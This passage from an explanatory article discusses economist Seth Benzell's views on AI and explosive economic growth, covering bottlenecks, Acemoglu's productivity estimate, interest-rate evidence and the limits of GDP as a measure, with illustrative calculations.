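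Fradkin objected more specifically that the hardware score credits hardware researchers with improvements that came partly from software designers, phone makers and the savings from producing chips in huge numbers. Halperin also accepted this objection, and said a corrected estimate would show that ideas are getting harder to find at a faster rate, which would make an explosion less likely. Because the 13% figure depends heavily on hardware, the true threshold could be a good deal higher.

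Research may also be hard to speed up by adding researchers. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that standard models assume any number of researchers can usefully work at the same time, but in practice some steps have to wait for the results of others. The post still concludes that automated research would probably lead to an explosion, but perhaps later than those models suggest.

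Benzell still considers the elasticity of substitution the most important number, this time between whole sectors of the economy. Halperin told him that the paper left out bottlenecks to focus on ideas getting harder to find, and put the chance that bottlenecks won't matter at only 5% or 10%. The 13% threshold assumes an elasticity of one, the middle row of the table above, where output has no ceiling. With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker eventually adds almost nothing to output.

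In the 2026 working paper, Davidson and colleagues address bottlenecks and find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to keep ahead of the slowdown. This is a substantive reply to Benzell, but many of the remaining tasks are physical, and AI can take them over only as fast as people pay for and build robots.

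## What he expects, and how he regards the modest estimates

Benzell expects AI to become very capable fairly soon, which puts him fairly close to the people who predict explosive growth. He disagrees with them about how quickly capable AI would raise output.

### How capable he thinks AI will become

Around November 2025, Benzell and Fradkin discussed a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Justified Posteriors*. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, AI would be able to do month-long projects by the end of the decade.

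As an example from their own work, the hosts considered whether an AI system given a data set and a research question could write a solid second draft of an economics paper by itself. Before they discussed the study, Benzell put the chance at 50% within five years and more than 90% within ten. Fradkin also said 50% within five years, and thought it almost certain within ten.

In another episode from the same period, Benzell predicted that within five years AI would be doing what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called "normal science" on its own, solving puzzles within an accepted theory. He doubted that it could produce the revolutions that replace such theories. If he is right, AI could speed up a great deal of research while the largest advances still depend on a few people.

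Even a 90% chance of a good economics paper is little evidence about world output, because writing one needs no new equipment. In the Halperin interview, Fradkin said that METR's tasks don't represent most work and that we can learn little from them about robotics, which he thinks any economic transformation will eventually need. Benzell agreed, saying that "only a computer scientist would think that computer science is the final task."

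With its default settings, GATE predicts the boom in 2027, about three years before Benzell thought AI would have a 50% chance of drafting the paper.

### Acemoglu's estimate with better AI

Benzell told a podcast guest in 2026 that Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* was "a favorite paper of this podcast". Marginal Revolution's *New AI and economics podcast* (2025) lists it among the show's early topics, and the hosts interviewed Acemoglu in September 2026. Benzell also used the paper's method to look for assumptions that would justify GATE's forecast, and he described GDPval, an OpenAI test of AI on paid work, as an attempt to apply Acemoglu's approach task by task.

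Benzell can use the method without accepting Acemoglu's estimate of a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years. An AI system that could draft an economics paper on its own would save much more research labour than the 27% Acemoglu assumed, and Benzell thought such a system was as likely as not to exist by about 2030.

But better AI raises the estimate less than one might expect. Suppose, as an illustration that is not Benzell's, that AI did all of Acemoglu's tasks with no human labour at all. Labour makes up about 53% of their cost, so the gain would be

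4.6% × 53% ≈ 2.4%

over ten years. The 4.6% is the share of the economy where Acemoglu expects firms to find AI worth using. If firms also used it for every task it could affect, about a fifth of the economy, the gain would be around 11%, or 1% a year. Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate for changes this large, but it shows how someone can expect very capable AI and only modest growth for a decade. Acemoglu's result depends heavily on how much work firms hand over.

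Benzell's point that AI can also improve tasks machines already do would raise the figure, because Acemoglu's savings all come from labour.

Benzell has also studied much larger changes than those Acemoglu estimates. In one scenario he described to Halperin, AI takes over 50% to 70% of jobs and workers' share of national income falls from about 60% to 20%. He did not say how likely he thought this was. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation gives a rough idea of what it could do to output. If people still did 40% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, output would rise about sixfold. That would add about 6% a year to growth if it took 30 years, or about 20% a year if it took ten. Either rate would transform the economy but fall short of Davidson's 30%.

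### Forecasts for 2050

Benzell does not appear to have given a probability of explosive growth for any date after 2027. His guests have been more forthcoming. In May 2026, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks* put the questions from a survey of economists to Goldfarb, a University of Toronto economist and co-author of *Prediction Machines*.

The survey describes three ways AI could progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI can help with research about as well as a PhD student. In the moderate one, it can complete coding tasks that take five days. In the rapid one, it outperforms the best people in research and leadership, and robots can do nearly all physical tasks. On average, the economists put the chances at 39%, 47% and 14%. Goldfarb was more optimistic about the technology. He split his probability evenly between moderate and rapid progress, then said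 he should have left 5% or 10% for slow progress.

Even so, his growth forecast was ordinary. He expected GDP to be growing by 2% to 3% a year in 2050, and the economists' answer was 2.5%. Fradkin asked what Benzell would say if he knew that progress would be rapid. The transcript attributes to Benzell the reply that it is hard to get above 3%, but Goldfarb then explains why, so the remark may well be Goldfarb's and is poor evidence of what Benzell expects. Goldfarb blamed bottlenecks in the economy, but answered "we'll find out" when Benzell asked which would be the biggest.

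That answer is honest, but it leaves the forecast weakly supported. Robots that can do nearly every physical task would remove many of the bottlenecks economists usually mention. For growth to stay at 3% in that world, something else would have to be scarce, and Goldfarb did not say what. Benzell suggested that people might take their gains as leisure rather than higher output, but Goldfarb thought bottlenecks mattered more.

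### What interest rates imply

Benzell has said more about whether investors expect explosive growth soon. The argument that persuaded him comes from *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which Halperin wrote with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish. People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have even less. If enough people thought this way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. So if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should already be high.

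A standard formula for the real rate is

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is their chance each year of dying before they can spend their savings, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, and γ is how much they dislike having far more to spend in one year than another.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and the risk of death is small enough to ignore. The interest rate is then 3% if people expect growth of 2%, and 31% if they expect growth of 30%. A 10% annual risk of human extinction would add about ten percentage points to either rate.

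When Halperin spoke to Benzell and Fradkin, American real interest rates were about 1.8% on ten-year bonds, in line with the previous 25 years, and 2.6% on 30-year bonds, which was slightly high. Both had risen since 2021, when long-term real rates were negative, but Halperin doubted that AI was the main reason.

Benzell first responded to the argument by calling it "so dumb" in a comment on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog. He had been working on the idea that people who expect powerful AI will save less, even as real interest rates fell around the world. To reconcile the two, he had looked for reasons that rates could stay low while AI advanced. One was the scarce human input in his work with Brynjolfsson. Another was a surplus of savings, as a growing Asian middle class sought safe places to put money for retirement. Those savings could fund a lot of automation before interest rates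 had to rise.

Halperin persuaded him by replying that neither explanation applied to the paper's more extreme scenario, where growth reaches 30% a year or everyone dies. Benzell later said that "nothing has moved my priors so much as this paper", though he acknowledged that it might only have changed his definitions.

Fradkin was not convinced. He doubted that investors see only two possible futures, extinction or enormous wealth. Uncertain people often save more as a precaution, which pushes interest rates down. A few people might also end up with most of the gains, so everyone else would still have a reason to save.

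A calculation with the same assumptions supports Fradkin's point about uncertainty. Suppose investors think growth may jump from 2% to 30% five years from now and stay there.

| Chance they give to the jump | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

A 10% chance of the jump raises the interest rate by less than one percentage point. After ten years, people would be about four times as rich if the jump happened and a fifth richer if it did not. An extra dollar matters much more to them in the second case, so they save mainly for that case. Low interest rates are therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that they have ruled it out.

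Halperin's own beliefs fit this reading. He put the chance of things "getting really crazy" before 2030 at 10% or 15%, and thought transformative AI would most likely arrive between 2035 and 2050. He said he was offering a check on the shortest timelines. Benzell pressed him several times on how much a rise in rates would change his probability. Halperin declined to give a number, but said that a rise of one more percentage point would surprise and interest him. Under the table's assumptions, such a rise would mean that investors had gone from ignoring the jump to giving it about a 13% chance.

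Fradkin also doubted that interest rates would give much warning. He thought that by the time enough investors expected 30% growth, other statistics would have made it obvious. For instance, spending on data centres and energy might have reached 5% or 10% of GDP. Halperin replied that rates respond to what people expect, so they can rise before anyone has built the data centres. He conceded that this depends on how quickly markets take in new information.

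Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, was also sceptical. In Justified Posteriors' *Noah Smith on Blogging, AI Economics, and Elite Overproduction*, he said he did not trust any model of real interest rates, because too many poorly understood forces affect them. He also asked who would be borrowing if the world were about to end. Benzell answered that a project might pay off in three years and the world might end in four.

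Smith still agreed that investors do not expect explosive growth. He preferred to look at share prices, and thought Nvidia and the big cloud companies would be worth far more if investors expected them to capture much of the gains from 20% growth. Halperin trusts share prices less, because faster growth does not clearly make shares more valuable. Investors could be wrong, since they have no experience of such a change. Halperin also complained that there is no good long-term market for betting directly on advanced AI.

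### What GDP could miss

Benzell's one-in-a-thousand estimate for 2027 left some room for the possibility that life will improve much faster than official statistics show. To measure growth, statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Suppose a $100 treatment used to give patients one extra year of life and a new one gives them ten for the same price. Statisticians would record no growth if they treated the two as the same product, but a tenfold rise in output from that treatment if they counted years of life.

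Fradkin put a similar case to Goldfarb, in which AI finds a cure for cancer and robots deliver it cheaply. Goldfarb thought people would gain enormously but GDP might hardly reflect it, just as he believes GDP failed to reflect the full value of antibiotics and flush toilets. Medicine could become like farming, which grew so productive that food is now only a small part of spending.

Benzell disagreed about medicine. People can only eat so much, but he thinks they will keep buying more years of life as the price falls. Suppose health care takes $20 of every $100 that people spend, and its price falls by 90%. If people buy 50% more care, their spending on it drops to $3. If they buy 20 times as much, it rises to $40. In the second case, further improvements in health care would add far more to measured growth, because each sector counts in proportion to what people spend on it.

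He had put a similar idea to Smith, who thought growth above 20% in any of the next 20 years was unlikely because of land use, regulation and the need to build physical things. Smith said AI might produce endless films and apps, but people spend relatively little on them. If digital goods were 10% of spending and nothing else grew, they would have to grow by 200% in a year to raise GDP by 20%. Smith instead expected Baumol's cost disease, in which one sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, and people spend a larger share of their money on the sectors that have not improved.

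Benzell asked whether high-quality digital products could ever make up 99% of consumption. He suggested medical treatments, therapy and personal services as examples, and said he could get them to a sizable share of the economy "if I use my imagination". Smith accepted that this was possible but did not know whether these categories would grow fast enough. Benzell was testing how far the argument could go, and gave no sign that he expected 99%.

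His reply about years of life is the stronger point, because people might want more of them almost without limit. But AI would still have to produce the treatments. Trials take time, and Smith pointed out that governments could restrict the use of AI in health care.

Benzell wants to keep using GDP. He told Goldfarb that it is useful for questions about war and public finance, and that at least economists can measure it. The alternative is to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab do this by asking people in experiments how much money they would accept to give something up, but Benzell considers the results highly limited. The podcast returned to the subject in August 2026 with an episode on Trammell and Jones's paper about measuring living standards.

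GDP could also overstate AI's benefits. Benzell reminded Goldfarb of Acemoglu's warning about harmful new work such as online manipulation. Companies would pay for it and statisticians would count it as output, even if it left people worse off. Benzell asked whether Goldfarb still expected welfare to grow faster than GDP. Goldfarb would not say which products are good for people, and Benzell did not give his own answer.
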